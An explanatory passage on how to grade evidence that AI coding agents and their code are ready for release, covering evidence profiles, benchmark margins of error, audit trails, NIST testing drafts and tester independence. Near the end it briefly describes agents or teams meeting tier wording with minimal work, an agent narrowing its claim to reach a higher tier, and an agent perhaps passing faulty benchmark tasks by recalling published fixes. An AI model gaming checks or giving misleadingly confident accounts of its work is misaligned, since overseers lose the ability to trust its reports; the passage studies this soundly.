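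A profile avoids these problems by rating several factors separately and comparing each with what the context of use requires. In the invented example below, the service has passed an independent tester's hidden checks and the 40-retry trial.

| Factor | Evidence so far | Enough for a demonstration without real money? | Enough for all customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A manager approved "one charge per key" | Yes | No, because nobody has decided what should happen with two browser tabs |
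| Independence | A separate tester worked from the specification | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions | One server, with time-outs but no crashes | Yes | No, because the full service will use several servers |
| Amount | 40 retries in the trial | Yes | No, because the rate could be as high as 7% |
| Version | All results come from the code awaiting release | Yes | Yes, until something changes |

This service would be at tier 4 on the ladder. The profile shows that it is ready for a demonstration but not for all customers, and that the team next has to settle the rule about tabs, then test many more retries on several servers.

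The evidence needed depends on the software. Sion and April suggest that a text-formatting tool could rely on a few example-based tests, while an access rule might need tests that catch every fault deliberately introduced into its checks. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, which documents the hazards, the operating conditions and the remaining risk.

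Establishing that evidence is independent also takes more than marking "yes" in a table. Wang and colleagues describe two engineering reports that rely on the same faulty mesh, the grid on which a simulation runs. The reports may agree perfectly, but the second adds little evidence to the first.

### Claims about an agent's success rate

A claim such as "resolves 80% of issues" means little unless it names the benchmark. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. The review treats the gap as a sign of inflated scores, but the benchmarks contain different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in their difficulty.

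A benchmark's size limits how precise its scores can be. With 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading agents on SWE-bench Verified and could not reliably tell apart the agents in any pair. It proposes grouping such agents together instead of ranking them.

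A single run also can't show how consistent an agent is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times. One agent might always fail the same 20% of tasks, while another fails a different 20% each time. Both score 80%, but a company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it is known to fail. The comment proposes reporting consistency, robustness to changed conditions, how well the agent predicts its own failures, and how much harm those failures cause. It adds that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

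Ganhotra wants an audit trail to accompany every published score. It should contain:

- the results of any manual review, including which tasks the reviewers removed
- details that the tests require but the instructions leave out
- the steps taken to limit leaks of the answers into training data
- the remaining uncertainty
- a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks, if there is one

Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's tasks have faulty tests. One agent passes 90% of the sound tasks and 40% of the faulty ones, and another passes 78% and 88%. Both score 80% overall, so a separate score on the sound tasks is needed to show that the first agent does better on them. That score would also raise the question of how the second agent passed so many of the faulty tasks, perhaps by remembering the published fixes.

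Outsiders can calculate that second score only if they know which tasks are faulty. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the overall findings of its benchmark audits but not its labels for individual tasks. Scores on private benchmarks are even harder to check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal benchmark called Expert-SWE without disclosing how it had chosen or reviewed the tasks. Outside readers have little evidence for that score beyond OpenAI's own report, even if OpenAI tested the model carefully.

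An audit trail should also distinguish finding no leak from not looking for one. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) does this by marking missing evidence as unknown. Its auditors searched the web for 20 benchmark tasks to see whether the answers were easy to find. They treated each suspicious result as a lead that a person had to confirm from the original source.

Readers need more than an agent's code to check its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that carry out scientific research, mostly by writing and running code. Of 24 working systems, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution traces. A seed lets someone repeat the same random choices, and a trace records what the agent did. With only the code, a reader can run the system again but may get a different result,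 and can't tell whether the original result was luck. The survey covers research agents, so the percentages may differ for commercial coding agents.

### What a testing standard could add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing material for a general standard on testing AI. Its detailed outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), separates verification from validation much as IEEE Standard 1012 does, and adds that validation requires knowing the user's situation and needs.

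By these definitions, a developer can't validate an agent for every buyer by publishing one score. A bank would have to find out whether the agent can handle the bank's own code, rules and risks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a separate draft, describes a four-stage method for building such an assessment around an organisation's objectives.

Under the outline for the standard, evaluators would report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain their results are, how far the results generalise, and how changes over time might affect them. An assurance report has similar entries. But the outline doesn't prescribe particular methods, because AI testing is changing too quickly, so it wouldn't specify how many retries a payment service needs.

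The proposal is also far from being a standard. In July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for AI testing, while the companion proposal on documentation had reached a first public draft. NIST plans to submit the finished text to standards bodies, which can change it, and any resulting standard would be voluntary. A more specific NIST draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run and report benchmarks. NIST acknowledges, however, that benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

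### Costs and weaknesses of grading

Someone has to read the evidence, and if an agent makes 50 changes a day and each assurance report takes ten minutes to review, the reviews will take more than eight hours. Sion and April expect their contracts to remain manageable because the contracts grow with the number of requirements and risks, not with the amount of code, but they haven't measured how long people take to review them. A team could reserve full reports for changes that affect money, access or stored data and rely on automatic tests for the rest, though some changes that look harmless will turn out not to be.

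People may also award grades that are too high, especially if they want to release the software. "Independent" is an easy label to stretch. Sion and April divide independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the tester doesn't share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files.
- Managerial independence means that the builder's process can't start, configure or stop the tester.
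- Incentive independence means that the tester has nothing to gain from the builder's success.

A second agent that the builder starts and instructs might meet the technical condition for independence but would fail the managerial one. A grade for independence should therefore state which conditions are met, and someone outside the project should check a sample of the grades.

Once a release depends on reaching a tier, people and agents have a reason to meet its wording with as little work as possible. If the rule requires "representative operating conditions", a team can choose the mildest conditions that qualify. Agreeing on the conditions before anyone writes the code makes this harder. An agent can also reach a higher tier by narrowing its claim from "retries never charge twice" to "one retry on one server charged once". The narrower claim is honest and often an improvement, but readers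 will be misled if a manager later summarizes it as "retries never charge twice".

Evidence for the two kinds of claim also goes out of date at different times. If a developer updates the agent after it has written the payment code, the tests of that code still count because the code hasn't changed, but the agent's benchmark score describes the old version. A new database could invalidate the payment tests without affecting the agent's score. Wang and colleagues therefore tie each result to particular versions. A result for an old design remains a true record of that design, but an agent can't use it to approve the new one. Developers such as Cursor, which can release a new model every five hours, can't practically repeat every slow evaluation, but they can rerun the quick checks each time and state which version the older results describe.

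The main weakness is that nobody has shown that such tiers or reports improve release decisions. Sion and April couldn't measure how often their tests would stop a bad release, because every finished program was correct. They call for a study of whether assurance reports give people a more accurate idea of when to release software than ordinary test results do.

A detailed report might make people too confident. In one of Gao's experiments, agents repaired a bug in all four attempts with an explanatory note and in one of two attempts without one. But the notes were wrong about which part of the code caused the bug. A reviewer who saw only the successful repairs would have had good reason to trust the incorrect explanation.
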